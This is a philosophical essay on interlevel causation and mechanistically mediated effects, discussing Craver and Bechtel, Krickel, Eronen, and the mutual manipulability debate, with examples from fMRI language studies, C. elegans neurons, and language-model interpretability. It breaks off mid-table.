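# Interlevel causation and mechanistically mediated effects in top-down experiments

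## Mechanisms, levels and top-down experiments

Interlevel causation is a supposed causal relation between a whole and its working parts. Philosophers of science have long disputed whether it exists, and much of the dispute is about how to interpret a common kind of experiment. In a top-down experiment, a researcher starts or changes the behavior of a whole system and measures what the parts do. Neuroscientists do this when they give a person a task in a brain scanner. Researchers who study artificial neural networks do it when they give a language model two different prompts and compare what happens inside the model.

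One task that neuroscientists use to find the brain regions that handle language compares reading sentences with reading nonsense. In *A 3.5-minute-long reading-based fMRI localizer for the language network*, 24 adults read strings of twelve items, each shown for 450 milliseconds, while a scanner tracked blood flow in their brains. Some strings were sentences ("THE SPEECH THAT THE POLITICIAN PREPARED WAS TOO LONG FOR THE MEETING"), and others were pronounceable nonsense (one began "LAS TUPING CUSARISTS"). Both kinds showed letters at the same pace, so subtracting the brain's response to nonsense from its response to sentences should remove the part due to seeing letters and leave the part due to comprehension, which involves retrieving words, building syntax and combining meanings. *The Extended Language Network* uses the same contrast and gives this rationale. A network of frontal and temporal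 regions reliably responds more to the sentences, and according to *The cerebellum specializes for language*, the contrast also works in many languages and when people listen instead of reading.

The prompt experiment copies this design. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025), researchers gave language models grammatical sentences and matching ungrammatical ones. They recorded each unit's activation (its numerical value for a given input) at the end of each sentence, used a t-test to compare the size of the activations in the two conditions, and selected the 1% of units with the highest scores. They took the method from AlKhamissi and colleagues, who, according to *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025), had given models sentences and lists of nonwords, much as in the scanner experiments.

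The first result is naturally reported as understanding a sentence activating the temporal lobe. The whole person understands the sentence, and the activity in the temporal lobe is presumably part of that understanding. This raises the question of whether the whole changed its parts or something else, such as the words on the screen, changed both. The same question arises for the model and its units. In *Top-down causation without top-down causes*, Craver and Bechtel (2007) answer that wholes and parts do not cause changes in each other in such cases, and that there is only ordinary causation combined with a part-whole relation. Evaluating their answer requires fairly exact terms.

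### Mechanisms and their components

In this literature, a phenomenon is the behavior of a whole system that someone wants to explain, such as a person understanding a sentence, a heart beating, or a model continuing a text grammatically. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) gives a minimal definition: a mechanism for a phenomenon consists of parts whose activities and interactions, organized in a particular way, are responsible for it. This definition is deliberately broad, so a mechanism need not serve a purpose, work more than once, or be in one place.

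A mechanism must have a phenomenon. Craver, Glennan and Povich, in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, point out that there is no mechanism of a worm or of its nervous system, only mechanisms for the things they do. A stopped clock seems to have working parts only because we imagine it running and then ask which parts matter to its running.

A component is always a component for something. Craver, in *Levels*, gives the example of a pool player called Eric. Eric's hair is part of Eric but not part of the mechanism by which he makes a shot, whereas the muscles that move his arm are part of that mechanism. The muscles, unlike the hair, have a relation to the shot that philosophers call constitutive relevance.

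### Levels are local

A component is one mechanistic level below the mechanism it belongs to. Craver illustrates this with spatial memory. The top level is an animal learning its way through a maze. The hippocampus is a component of this activity, so it is one level down. This brain region seems to form a map of the surroundings, in part through lasting changes in the connections between its pyramidal cells. Those changes are at the next level down, and the particular kind of receptor molecule they depend on is at the level below that.

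Craver's levels differ from the older and more familiar layers that Paul Oppenheim and Hilary Putnam described in 1958. Oppenheim and Putnam divided the world into six layers (elementary particles, atoms, molecules, cells, organisms, societies) and gave each its own science. In their scheme, every cell is below every organ. In Craver's, a cell in the hippocampus is below the hippocampus provided it contributes to what the hippocampus does, and it is neither above nor below a kidney, because it contributes nothing to what kidneys do. The sciences don't correspond to Craver's levels either, since neuroscience alone covers everything from ions to the behavior of whole animals. A part cannot be bigger than its whole, so size follows the ordering of levels, but it doesn't define them.

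This removes much of the false mystery. Causation between large and small things is common and is not puzzling in itself. Viruses infect elephants, for example, and a five-millimeter louse can attach itself to a thirteen-meter whale. It becomes puzzling when the small thing is a working part of the large one.

Some philosophers doubt that the notion of mechanistic levels is useful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several, including James DiFrisco, who objects that it adds nothing to the claim that certain things compose others. That may be true, but it hardly counts against using the notion here, since composition is exactly what makes interlevel causation hard to understand. The notion's narrowness can cause misunderstanding, though. Defenders of "downward causation" sometimes mean only that a higher-level variable affects a lower-level one, without requiring that the lower-level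 variable describe a part of whatever the higher-level one describes. They can then agree with a critic about what happens in a case and disagree only about what to call it.

### Causing and constituting

When a microwave oven heats a bowl of soup, the microwaves cause the molecules to move faster, and this faster average motion constitutes the soup's being hot. Craver illustrates the difference between causation and constitution with a mistake that the philosopher Paul Churchland found in an early edition of the *Betty Crocker Cookbook*. The cookbook apparently explained that the excited molecules then rub against one another and heat the soup by friction, which treats the constitutive relation as a second causal step. Constitution takes no time, and nothing passes from the molecules to the soup.

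Temperature is an easy case because it is an average, so it doesn't matter which molecule is where. A mechanism also depends on how its parts are arranged. The movements of the heart's chambers constitute a heartbeat only if they happen in the right order. Still, saying that the movements cause the heartbeat would be as odd as saying that the molecules warm the soup.

The two relations are used to answer different questions. The entry on mechanistic explanation in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science illustrates this with memory. Explaining how children become able to recall episodes from their lives calls for a causal history, whereas explaining how people encode such episodes calls for an account of the parts and their organization.

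### Supervenience and interventions

Philosophers often call the relation between a whole and its parts supervenience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the standard slogan: "there cannot be an A-difference without a B-difference." For example, two tables cannot differ in solidity without some difference in their atoms. But the parts can usually differ without a difference in the whole. Many physicalists think that two people could have exactly the same pain with somewhat different brain chemistry.

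Supervenience is a pattern of covariation that leaves open what explains the pattern. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives two examples. A circle's area supervenes on its radius, and its radius on its area, yet they can't each explain the other. And 2 + 2 = 4 supervenes trivially on the color of anyone's T-shirt, because it could not have been otherwise. The behavior of a whole supervenes on its parts together with their organization, not on any single component, so an animal might run the maze differently while a given cell does what it did before.

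The other idea concerns causation itself. On the account that the philosopher James Woodward developed, X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y. Everything depends on what counts as an intervention, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* gives four conditions, from Woodward and Christopher Hitchcock, for an intervention I on X with respect to Y:

1. I alone fixes the value of X, overriding whatever normally causes X.
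2. I does not affect Y by any route that bypasses X. A doctor who hands out a useless drug may speed recovery through the placebo effect, and that would not make the drug a cause of recovery.
3. Nothing that causes I affects Y by such a route either.
4. I leaves unchanged every other cause of Y, apart from those on the path from I through X to Y.

A barometer shows why observation is not enough to establish causation. Low air pressure causes both a low reading (X) and a storm (Y), so the reading predicts the storm, and P(Y | X = x) differs from P(Y). If someone instead sets the needle by hand without first checking the air pressure, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl writes as do(X = x), then P(Y | do(X = x)) = P(Y), because moving the needle does not affect the weather. The third condition excludes an experimenter who checks the air pressure before deciding where to set the needle,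 because the needle's position would then still be correlated with storms.

Together, the two ideas seem to pose a problem for top-down experiments. If the behavior of a whole supervenes on its organized parts, nobody can change the whole without changing something about the parts at the same time. If the part under study is among those that change, then its change is already included in the change to the whole, so the intervention did not reach the part by way of the whole, as the second condition requires.

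### The parts of a language model

Software splits a language model's prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each into a long list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers, several dozen in a typical model. Each layer contains attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a block of units, often called neurons, that processes each token's list separately. After the last layer, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next.

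A forward pass is one run of the model from input to output. Activations are the numbers computed along the way, and they vary with the prompt. Weights are the numbers that determine how strongly one part of the network affects another. Training fixes the weights, and they stay the same in ordinary use. To produce text, the software picks a token using the model's output probabilities, adds it to the end of the input, and runs the model again on the longer input, repeating this for each new token.

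The layers of a network are not mechanistic levels, though the terms are easy to confuse. An early layer acts on a later one, as one stage of a process acts on the next, but is not a component of it, so the causation between them is not interlevel. The whole in this case is something like the model's continuing a sentence with the right verb form, and the candidate components are whatever inside the network contributes to that.

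A model's neurons, attention heads and weights may not be the parts of its mechanisms. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) warns that they often fail to match up with any one meaningful role. Many researchers therefore adopt the working assumption, set out in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), that activations encode "features", that successive layers combine these into "circuits", and that the circuits carry out algorithms a person could follow. Some such choice of parts is unavoidable, because saying that a model predicts the next token or multiplies matrices merely redescribes what it does, as Millière and Buckner (2024) argue in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part II*.

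### Acting on parts and acting on wholes

Craver and his co-authors distinguish three experiments that scientists use to find out whether a part is a component.

| Experiment | What the researcher manipulates | What the researcher measures |
|---|---|---|
| Inhibiting a part (bottom-up) | Removes or silences the part, then starts the phenomenon in the usual way | Whether the usual result still follows |
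| Stimulating a part (bottom-up) | Drives the part directly | Whether the usual result appears |
| Activating the whole (top-down) | Sets up the conditions that normally start the phenomenon | What the part does, and whether the usual result follows |

Lesion studies belong in the first row. Their equivalent in neural networks is ablation, which means switching units off. *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025) disabled 5,228 neurons that seemed to track grammatical categories, about 1.1% of the 458,752 in a 32-layer model. This changed the grammatical category of the predicted next word 41.2% of the time on average. Disabling the same number of randomly chosen neurons in each layer changed it only about 3.6% of the time.

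That is a big gap, but inhibition can disrupt performance without targeting a component of the mechanism. Stopping an animal's heart would also stop it from completing the maze, but the heart is not a component of spatial memory. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* raises a related worry about earlier ablation work, including that of AlKhamissi and colleagues. Setting units to zero can push a network into states that never occur in normal use, and the damage may come from zeroing a few units with unusually extreme activations. A random control doesn't fully address this worry, because a random sample would seldom include such units.

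Stimulation works the other way round. A neuroscientist passes current into a cell or gives a drug that mimics a natural signal, and a researcher working on a language model can "steer" it by adding to its activations partway through a forward pass. In both bottom-up experiments, the manipulation reaches the part before the measured result occurs, so both look like ordinary causation. Craver once proposed that successful experiments in both directions, from part to whole and from whole to part, are enough to show that something is a component.

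The two experiments at the start of this section belong in the bottom row, with the nonwords and the ungrammatical sentences as control conditions, but neither fits the row completely. Participants in *The Extended Language Network* pressed a button only when a drawing of a hand appeared, which kept them alert but did not measure whether they had understood anything. The search for grammar-sensitive units likewise compared activations and did not depend on what the model would have written next. The researchers also did not intervene directly on the whole in either experiment. They controlled a string of words, on a screen or in a prompt, which was there before any understanding or processing of it had begun.

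## How a tennis match changes a player's muscle cells

When Hal starts playing tennis, his muscle cells soon take up more glucose from his blood and break it down. It is natural to explain this change by saying that he started to play. Craver and Bechtel use this example because causation from a whole to its parts seems most plausible in cases like this. They think the explanation is a good one and deny only that it describes a cause running from Hal's playing down to his cells.

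They accept that wholes are causes. They assume that a mechanism can affect other things, and be affected by them, in ways that would be impossible for any of its parts alone. For example, Hal can return a ball, and his opponent can make him run. The dispute is only about whether there is also causation between Hal and his own working parts.

### From a serve to a glucose molecule

Muscles get the energy to contract from ATP, a molecule that releases energy when it loses one of its three phosphate groups and becomes ADP. Cells make more ATP partly through glycolysis, a series of reactions that breaks down glucose. Craver and Bechtel trace the change in Hal's cells through these reactions.

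| Step | Relation |
|---|---|
| Signals reach the junctions between Hal's nerves and his muscles. This activity is part of his playing tennis. | Constitutive |
| The signals make the muscle cells turn ATP into ADP, which releases energy for contraction. | Causal |
| The extra ADP takes phosphate groups from 1,3-diphosphoglycerate, a compound that forms partway through glycolysis. | Causal |
| The loss of phosphate from that compound lets reactions earlier in glycolysis go ahead. | Causal |
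| A glucose molecule takes a phosphate group from another ATP molecule, which starts the breakdown of the glucose. | Causal |
| Many such reactions together are the cell's increased use of glucose. | Constitutive |

The last row is implicit in their account. They also leave out much of the physiology (for example, working muscle cells move extra glucose transporters to their surface), but adding more reactions of the same kind would not affect the argument.

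In the causal rows, the causes are nerve signals, which are part of Hal's playing, and not the playing as a whole. When Hal starts to play, some of his components change, and his starting to play consists partly in that change. Those components then cause changes in others. Craver and Bechtel call this combination of causation and constitution a mechanistically mediated effect.

A physiologist could turn the story into a top-down experiment by asking Hal to play and measuring his glucose use. The request would affect Hal's ears and brain, his brain would send signals to his muscles, and the signals would set off the reactions. The physiologist would have changed Hal's cells by changing what he was doing. But the playing would not have acted on the cells as something separate from the signals, contractions and reactions that make it up.

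### Carried along or put to work

Parts can also change with a whole in a simpler way. Craver and Bechtel contrast Hal with Ignatius, who pushes a cart full of hotdogs to a street corner. Ignatius causes the loaded cart to move, but the cart's motion does not cause the hotdogs' motion, because moving a loaded cart includes moving its load. The cart's walls do push the hotdogs along (they would not push neutrinos passing through the cart), but that is one part of the loaded cart acting on another.

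When Hal swings his arm, his muscle cells are carried along with it. Their chemistry also changes, but someone had to discover this, because nobody could work it out just from knowing that he is playing tennis and that the cells are inside him. A top-down experiment is worth doing only when it can reveal changes like these. An experimenter who finds that a part changed along with the whole therefore still has to find out whether the part contributed to what the whole was doing.

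### The recipe

Craver and Bechtel think that the treatment they give Hal works for any legitimate claim that a whole changed one of its parts. It has three steps:

1. Find whatever started or changed the behavior of the whole.
2. Identify the change in one or more components that makes up the change in the whole, or some of it.
3. Trace ordinary causes from those components to the part in question.

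The causal chain is C → X₁ → X₂, where each arrow means "causes", C is the starting event, and X₁ and X₂ are changes in two components. Both changes are parts of W, the activity of the whole, but no arrow goes from W to X₂. The same analysis can also extend down through several levels. The match includes movements of Hal's arms, these include contractions of his muscles, and so on down to single molecules.

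For bottom-up claims, the constitutive step comes at the end. Suppose a general dies of a heart attack. Her heart stops pumping, oxygen stops reaching her tissues, and the tissues stop working. These steps are causal, but her death consists in enough of her body having stopped working and is not a further effect of it. Craver and Bechtel imagine an assassin who charges for stopping the general's bodily functions and then adds a fee for her death, which would be charging twice for the same thing. A virus that kills her is an ordinary cause because it is not one of her components, but a full account of how it killed her would end with the same constitutive step.

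The recipe works only where there is a mechanism to trace. Craver and Bechtel's hardest example is Charles Foster Kane, the newspaper owner in the film *Citizen Kane*, who loses his mother and his sled as a boy and remembers the sled as he dies. In their sketch of how this might happen, the experience produces a pattern of activity across his cortex, his hippocampus preserves it, and repeated reactivation over the years strengthens the matching connections in the cortex. They assume that some mechanism could explain what the sled means to him. People who doubt this will reject the translation. Craver and Bechtel reply that these people must then also deny that the memory is a mechanistic level above the neurons, so the question of causation between mechanistic levels doesn't arise for them. That reply is fair, but it leaves the doubters with the harder problem of explaining how something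 that no mechanism explains could affect neurons at all.

### Four arguments against interlevel causes

If the recipe works, we don't need interlevel causes to explain what happens to Hal's cells. Craver and Bechtel also give four reasons for thinking that such causes would be very strange. They don't call any of them decisive, and some are much stronger than others.

On one view of causation, a cause passes something on to its effect, such as a mark or some energy. Hal's playing could not pass energy to his muscle cells, because any energy in the cells is already energy in Hal. A whole and its part also never meet the way two colliding balls do, because the part is always inside the whole. But few philosophers accept this view, as Craver and Bechtel admit, and one of their own examples doesn't fit it. When the general's heart stops, his tissues fail because oxygen no longer reaches them.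 Nothing passes from the stopped heart to the tissues, yet Craver and Bechtel treat the stopped heart as an ordinary cause.

The argument from distinctness is much better. The philosopher David Lewis held that a cause and its effect must be distinct events, meaning that they are not identical, they do not overlap, and neither implies the other. For example, saying a whole sentence does not cause someone to say the first half of it, and speaking does not cause speaking loudly. Hal's playing overlaps with the reactions that are part of it, so by Lewis's standard it cannot cause them. Craver and Bechtel think that scientists already talk this way. When light reaches the eye, the molecule rhodopsin changes shape, which helps cause an electrical signal in the cell. Scientists do not call the change in rhodopsin a cause of the whole process that turns light into signals, because it is a stage of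 that process.

The principle doesn't depend on Lewis's theory of causation. Krickel, in *Saving the Mutual Manipulability Account of Constitutive Relevance*, cites a warning from Daniel Hausman and James Woodward that variables can be correlated without any causal explanation when their values share parts. Interventionists need some rule like this. Without one, they could conclude that lengthening the first half of a sentence causes the whole sentence to become longer, which would be absurd.

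Jaegwon Kim argues that simultaneous causation between levels would be circular. Suppose that Hal's playing causes a reaction in one of his cells, and that at the same moment the reaction causes him to be playing. Then neither can happen until the other does. The circle remains if the reaction constitutes the playing instead of causing it, because the playing still depends on the reaction. There is no circle if the influence takes time, since earlier playing could affect a later reaction, which could affect still later playing. Craver and Bechtel largely concede this, so Kim's argument counts only against instantaneous influence.

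Their last argument is that causation normally goes one way. The height of the sun determines the length of a shadow, but lengthening a shadow doesn't move the sun. Between levels, dependence seems to go both ways, since researchers can change a part and see the whole change, or the reverse. Craver and Bechtel think constitution explains this easily, because a change in the parts shows up as a change in the whole, and a change in the whole is also a change in at least some of its parts.

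But ordinary causes can also produce this two-way pattern. Contracting muscles use up ATP, which speeds up glycolysis, and glycolysis restores the ATP that the muscles need to keep contracting. Each step is a one-way cause, but an experimenter could intervene on either contraction or glycolysis and see an effect on the other. On a later account, components lie causally between the conditions that start a phenomenon and those that end it, and separate one-way causes explain the experiments in both directions. Effects in both directions are therefore weak evidence about which relation the experimenters have found.

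These experiments resemble ordinary tests for causes, which probably encourages talk of interlevel causation. Craver and Bechtel mention an old clue about how cells make proteins. Cells that secreted more contained more of the small bodies known as microsomes, whereas the number of mitochondria showed no such pattern. Someone looking for a cause might make the same comparison. Craver and Bechtel reply that such evidence shows that causes are at work, but not that any of them crosses levels.

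That leaves the principle of distinctness and an appeal to economy. Craver and Bechtel allow that someone could design a notion of causation that avoids all four objections. But if ordinary causes and constitution already account for everything that happens to Hal, the new notion seems unnecessary.

### Earlier stages and later parts

A cause must be distinct from its effect, so events that overlap cannot cause one another. But a tennis match takes time, and Hal's opening serve does not overlap with a reaction in his leg ten minutes later. Krickel uses this to argue that a whole can, in a sense, affect its own parts.

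Krickel distinguishes two ways of dividing up a process such as a mouse's search for a platform hidden in a pool of cloudy water. A temporal part is something the whole mouse does for part of the search, such as turning left. A spatial part is something that happens inside the mouse during the search, such as its hippocampus forming a map. If the mouse turns left and its hippocampus then becomes active in a new way, these are distinct events, and the first may cause the second. The new hippocampal activity may then cause the mouse to find the platform.

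Krickel builds a definition of constitutive relevance out of this. The activity of a part is relevant to a phenomenon if and only if:

1. it is a spatial part of the phenomenon;
2. some temporal part of the phenomenon causes it;
3. it causes some temporal part of the phenomenon.

A mouse's stomach normally fails the second and third conditions. But Krickel imagines a mouse with a weak stomach that growls whenever the animal moves fast, loudly enough to affect how the animal moves. The growling would count as relevant for that mouse, though not for mice in general.

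The first nerve signals of Hal's match are somewhat awkward for this account because there is no earlier stage of playing to cause them. Krickel responds by dividing the first stage more finely, but that helps only if the playing begins before the signals do.

It seems easy for Craver and Bechtel to explain the effect of Hal's serve without treating the serve itself as a cause. The serve includes nerve signals, which raise glucose use. If someone stimulated the same junctions electrically while Hal sat in a chair, his muscles would presumably use more glucose, so the serve seems to matter only because of the signals in it. The mouse's turn is harder to explain this way. When the mouse turns left, its whole body faces a new way, so it sees a different part of the room, which changes what its hippocampus does. No single muscle changed the view. One could say that the organized movements of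 all the muscles did, but those movements are the turn, or very nearly, so this hardly differs from what Krickel said. Craver and Bechtel also already accept that wholes can be causes, so they have little reason to deny that a turn can be one.

Krickel therefore seems to be right about influence that takes time, and the claim that causes never cross levels is too strong. But the proposal does not support the idea that an activity causes what its parts are doing at that moment. Krickel also agrees with Craver and Bechtel that constitutive relevance is not itself a causal relation.

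### What counts as the same level

Eronen (2013), in *No Levels, No Problems*, argues that the slogan also conflicts with Craver and Bechtel's own account of levels. In the eye, a rod cell releases glutamate from small sacs, and the glutamate attaches to binding sites on receptors in a neighboring cell. This is plainly causation. But the glutamate is a component of the sacs and the binding sites are components of the receptors, and on Craver and Bechtel's account, components of different components are not on the same level in any sense. So if causes acted only within levels, glutamate could not act on a receptor.

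Under Craver's partial definition, two things are on the same level only if they are components in the same mechanism and neither is a component of the other. Eronen shows that this puts far too much on one level if it is taken as a complete test. In Hal's case, a nerve ending would be on the same level as both a muscle cell and every working molecule inside that cell, since none of those molecules is a component of the nerve ending. One could restrict the test to direct components, meaning those that are not inside some intermediate component. But the outer segment of a rod cell, which may hold billions of light-sensitive molecules, would then share a level with a single sodium ion, even though the two differ in scale by a factor of at least ten million.

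Craver told Eronen that he no longer thinks he needs a definition of "same level", only a way to tell when things are on different levels. Eronen doubts that talk of levels makes sense without such a definition and would replace it with two simpler notions, composition and scale.

Yet Eronen agrees with Craver and Bechtel that the retina as a whole does not cause one of its own rod cells to fire, because composition is a non-causal kind of dependence. Craver and Bechtel can therefore give up the claim that causes stay within levels and still hold that a whole's activity does not cause the activities that make it up. In Hal's case, the nerve signals can cause the reactions whether or not the two share a level, because neither is part of the other. As Eronen notes, dropping levels does not answer Kim's separate argument that lower-level causes leave nothing for higher-level ones to cause.

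*Flat Mechanisms* contains a more drastic proposal than Eronen's. On this view, the input to a module in a network is the input to its input units, and its output is the output of its output units, so the module takes part in the same causal interactions as its units. Moving from the module to the units therefore changes only the perspective. Hal's case fits this fairly well, since a request to play reaches him by reaching his ears.

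### Wholes as constraints

Amin, in *The Philosopher's Error*, thinks that it makes sense for a whole to act on its parts. Eronen and Craver and Bechtel disagree, as does even Woodward, who defends downward causation between variables.

Amin's argument starts from Lauren Ross's work on constraints. A riverbank limits where water can go without setting it in motion, and moving the bank would change the flow. On an interventionist account, this can make the bank a cause. Amin adds that constraints are present throughout the process they shape, rather than before it, and are not as clearly separate from it as a triggering cause is. The relation between a whole and its parts has the same features, and Craver and Bechtel had argued from these features that it could not be causal. Amin argues that if constraints can be causes despite having these features, wholes can be too.

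Amin's example is the connectome, the brain's network of physical connections. Weninger and colleagues used brain scans to sort brain states by how statistically unusual their activity was, and then estimated the minimum energy needed to move from one state to another. They compared a model of the brain's actual wiring with a model that randomized the wiring but preserved features such as the strength of the connections. Transitions required less energy with the actual wiring, especially transitions to the unusual states. Amin concludes that the connectome, as a higher-level structure, influences the lower-level mechanisms that constitute it.

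The study suggests that the wiring makes a difference, although it compared two models and did not rewire a brain. It is much less clear that a whole is making this difference to its own parts. Ross counts a constraint as external to the process it limits, and Amin applies this condition to the connectome. But if the wiring is external to the changes in activity, those changes are not components of the wiring, and this is ordinary causation between two different things. Similarly, the layout of a metabolic pathway in Hal's cells limits which products the cells can make from glucose, but the pathway is not Hal, and he is not a constraint on it.

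Amin has a better case against the word "unintelligible". An interventionist can state quite precisely what it would take for a whole to affect one of its parts, so the claim that this happens is intelligible even if it is false.

### Parts that cause their wholes

Some also defend causation in the other direction, from parts to wholes. Krickel reports that Bert Leuridan accepts constitutive relevance as a special kind of causal relevance. The 2007 collapse of the Interstate 35W bridge in Minneapolis shows why someone might say that parts can cause their wholes to do things. Investigators blamed steel plates that joined the bridge's beams. The plates were half an inch thick and should have been at least an inch. Their failure was part of the collapse, and it is natural to say that it caused the collapse.

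Craver and Bechtel's approach suggests instead that the failure of the plates caused the *rest* of the collapse. Defenders of part-to-whole causation find this artificial, because nobody would normally pick out "the collapse apart from the plates" as an event unless they had a theory to protect. They can add that the bridge might have collapsed in some other way, so the collapse does not imply the failure of those particular plates. The two events still overlap, though. If the failure of the plates caused the whole collapse, and whatever causes an event also causes each of its parts, then the failure caused itself. A defender can reply that something can cause an event without causing every part of it.

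The two sides agree about which plates failed, what happened next and what thicker plates would have prevented, so their disagreement looks largely verbal. Even if the defenders were right, that would not support the claim that Hal's playing changed his cells. The corresponding claim about the bridge is that the collapse as a whole made the plates fail, but the plates failed first.

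## What tapping a worm's head can show about its neurons

A tap on the head makes the roundworm *C. elegans* back up. Biologists know all of the worm's neurons and how they connect. Touch neurons, including a left-right pair called ALML and ALMR, turn the tap into an electrical signal. Other neurons carry this signal to the motor neurons and muscles that move the worm backward.

Suppose a researcher puts an electrode in ALML, taps the worm's head, and finds that ALML fires as the worm reverses. Craver, Glennan and Povich, in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, use this as their main example of a top-down experiment. They don't cite anyone who did exactly this, and Aizawa (2025), in *Manipulationist New Mechanism*, treats the experiment as an imagined one. But many real experiments have the same form.

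The researcher wants to conclude that ALML is a component of the mechanism by which the worm backs up when touched. But if ALML's firing is part of the backing up, the backing up does not cause the firing. Craver and Bechtel argued the same about Hal's tennis and his muscle cells. It is then unclear what the researcher intervened on, and why the neuron's response should be evidence about the mechanism.

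### Mutual manipulability

Craver's original answer, in the 2007 book *Explaining the Brain*, was that a whole and its components are mutually manipulable. Let S be the worm and ψ its backing up when touched, and let X be ALML and φ its firing. On Craver's account, three findings are together enough to establish that φ is constitutively relevant to ψ:

1. X is part of S.
2. Some ideal intervention on φ changes ψ.
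3. Some ideal intervention on ψ changes φ.

An ideal intervention meets Woodward's conditions, so it must affect the second variable only through the first. Craver added that a part is irrelevant if neither kind of intervention works. If only one works, the account doesn't settle whether the part is relevant.

Top-down experiments are supposed to provide the third finding, but in 2016 Michael Baumgartner and Alexander Gebharter argued that nobody could obtain it. Their argument starts from supervenience, which means that whatever changes ψ also changes at least one component. They considered three ways to understand an intervention I on ψ that changes φ, and rejected them all.

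| Reading | Why it fails |
|---|---|
| I → ψ → φ | The whole would cause a change in its own part. |
| I → φ → ψ | The part would cause a change in the whole that contains it. |
| φ ← I → ψ | I would reach φ by a route that bypasses ψ, so it would not be an ideal intervention. |

Philosophers call an intervention of the last kind "fat-handed" because it changes more than its target, as a thick finger can press two piano keys at once.

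This argument has a small gap, because it shows that some component must change but not that ALML must. Craver and colleagues think the problem arises anyway. ALML's firing is part of the worm's backing up, so nobody can first make the worm back up and then see what ALML does.

Felipe Romero, in *Why there isn’t inter-level causation in mechanisms* (2015), describes the conflict as an inconsistent triad. In slightly simplified form, the three claims are:

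1. If an ideal intervention on one variable changes another, the first variable causes the second (Woodward).
2. Ideal interventions on a whole change its components, and ideal interventions on components change the whole (Craver).
3. Wholes and their components do not cause changes in each other.

These three claims cannot all be true. Leuridan, who counts constitutive relevance as causal, rejects the third. Romero keeps it and reinterprets the experiments. As Krickel explains Romero's proposal, a part is a component when two conditions hold. Every intervention on the whole must be fat-handed, meaning that it changes the whole and at least one component together. Every intervention on the part must likewise change the part and the whole together.

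Woodward responded by loosening his definition of an intervention, so that an intervention on ψ may also change whatever ψ supervenes on. This makes interventions on the worm's behavior possible again. But Krickel points out that it also brings back the original problem, because the worm's behavior then counts as a cause of its neuron's firing. Baumgartner and Gebharter suggested blocking this result by also requiring a cause to change before its effect.

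### Manipulating the starting conditions

Craver and his co-authors gave up the second claim in 2021. They now say that a researcher who taps the worm does not intervene on its backing up at all. The researcher brings about a starting condition, ψin, which is the tap, and later observes an end condition, ψout, which is the backward movement. ALML's firing comes in between. This gives a reading that Baumgartner and Gebharter had not considered:

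I → ψin → … → φ → … → ψout

Every arrow here represents ordinary causation. The tap comes before the firing and is not made up of it, so an intervention on the tap can meet all of Woodward's conditions. The tap has the same role as a sentence shown to someone in a scanner or a prompt given to a language model.

On this basis, Craver and colleagues replace mutual manipulability with a criterion they call "matched interlevel experiments". It has four conditions, which are together sufficient to establish that a part is a component:

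- **CR1i** (inhibiting the part): if a researcher brings about ψin while preventing or reducing φ, then ψout changes or fails to occur.
- **CR1e** (exciting the part): if a researcher stimulates φ directly, then ψout occurs.
- **CR2\*** (activating the whole): if a researcher brings about ψin and ψout follows, then φ occurs too.
- **Matching**: the activity that the researcher inhibits or stimulates in the first two experiments is of the same kind, and in an overlapping range, as the activity that the researcher detects in the top-down one.

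If each variable is simply on or off, the first three conditions predict these results for the worm:

| Experiment | Tap | ALML firing | Backward movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| CR1i | Set to on | Set to off | Measured as off |
| CR1e | Left off | Set to on | Measured as on |
| CR2* | Set to on | Measured as on | Measured as on |

The need for Matching is less obvious. Suppose a tap makes ALML fire in oscillating bursts, and a researcher then makes the worm reverse by driving ALML steadily at 80 spikes per second. The researcher might report that ALML was "activated" both times, although its firing pattern was different.

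Two causal claims about a neuron can also both be true but concern different ranges of firing. Brushing the worm's head with a hair makes ALML fire faster, and extreme stimulation of ALML can kill the cell, an effect called excitotoxicity. Brushing doesn't kill neurons, though, because it never raises the firing rate nearly high enough, so it would be wrong to combine the two results and conclude that it does. Craver and colleagues admit that they can't yet say in general how much the ranges must overlap for two such claims to be combined.

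### Causal betweenness

The four conditions concern evidence that a part is constitutively relevant to a phenomenon. Craver and colleagues also say that a part is relevant in this way when it lies causally between the phenomenon's starting and end conditions. ALML would be a component because the tap makes it fire and its firing helps move the worm backward.

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach tried to define causal betweenness using probabilities. Roughly, B is between A and C if P(C | B) > P(C | A) and P(C | A and B) = P(C | B). The second condition means that once we know B happened, learning that A happened doesn't change the probability of C. Wesley Salmon objected that an intermediate step can make an outcome less likely. If a soccer ball goes into the net off the referee's head, the bounce is between the kick and the goal, but it probably lowered the chance of a goal. Craver and his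 co-authors therefore require a continuous process in which A helps to produce B and B helps to produce C. They leave open what "produce" means, which is a gap because many mechanisms work by one part preventing another from acting.

Craver and his co-authors took much of their interpretation of the experiments from Totte Harinen. Harinen concluded that some of the relations these experiments reveal between levels are causal, because an input causes changes in a mechanism's parts and those changes cause an output. Craver and his co-authors avoid this conclusion by placing the tap and the backward movement outside the process that the tap begins and the movement ends, so that neither is at a higher or lower level than ALML. Kistler (2025), in *Constitution and Causation in Mechanisms*, instead places both at the level of the whole worm, which makes the tap's effect on ALML a downward one.

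They all agree that the tap makes ALML fire, so they seem to disagree mainly about whether the tap has a level. Harinen's conclusion doesn't support the view that a whole changes the parts that make it up at that moment, because a tap isn't made of neurons.

### A worm that passes for the wrong reasons

Baumgartner and Casini (2025), in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, argue that "causally between" is ambiguous. On a loose reading, ALML is between the tap and the movement if the tap makes some difference to ALML's firing and the firing makes some difference to the movement. CR2* together with either of the other two experiments would be enough to show that, and Matching would be unnecessary. The excitotoxicity example suggests that Craver and his co-authors want something stricter, that the very firing the tap produces helps to produce the movement.

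Baumgartner and Casini show that, on the stricter reading, a part can meet all four conditions without being between. Their example is abstract, but an imaginary worm can illustrate it. This worm has a touch neuron, the one under study, and a second neuron that fires whenever someone taps the worm. It can be in any of three bodily states.

| State | When the touch neuron fires | What makes the worm back up |
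|---|---|---|
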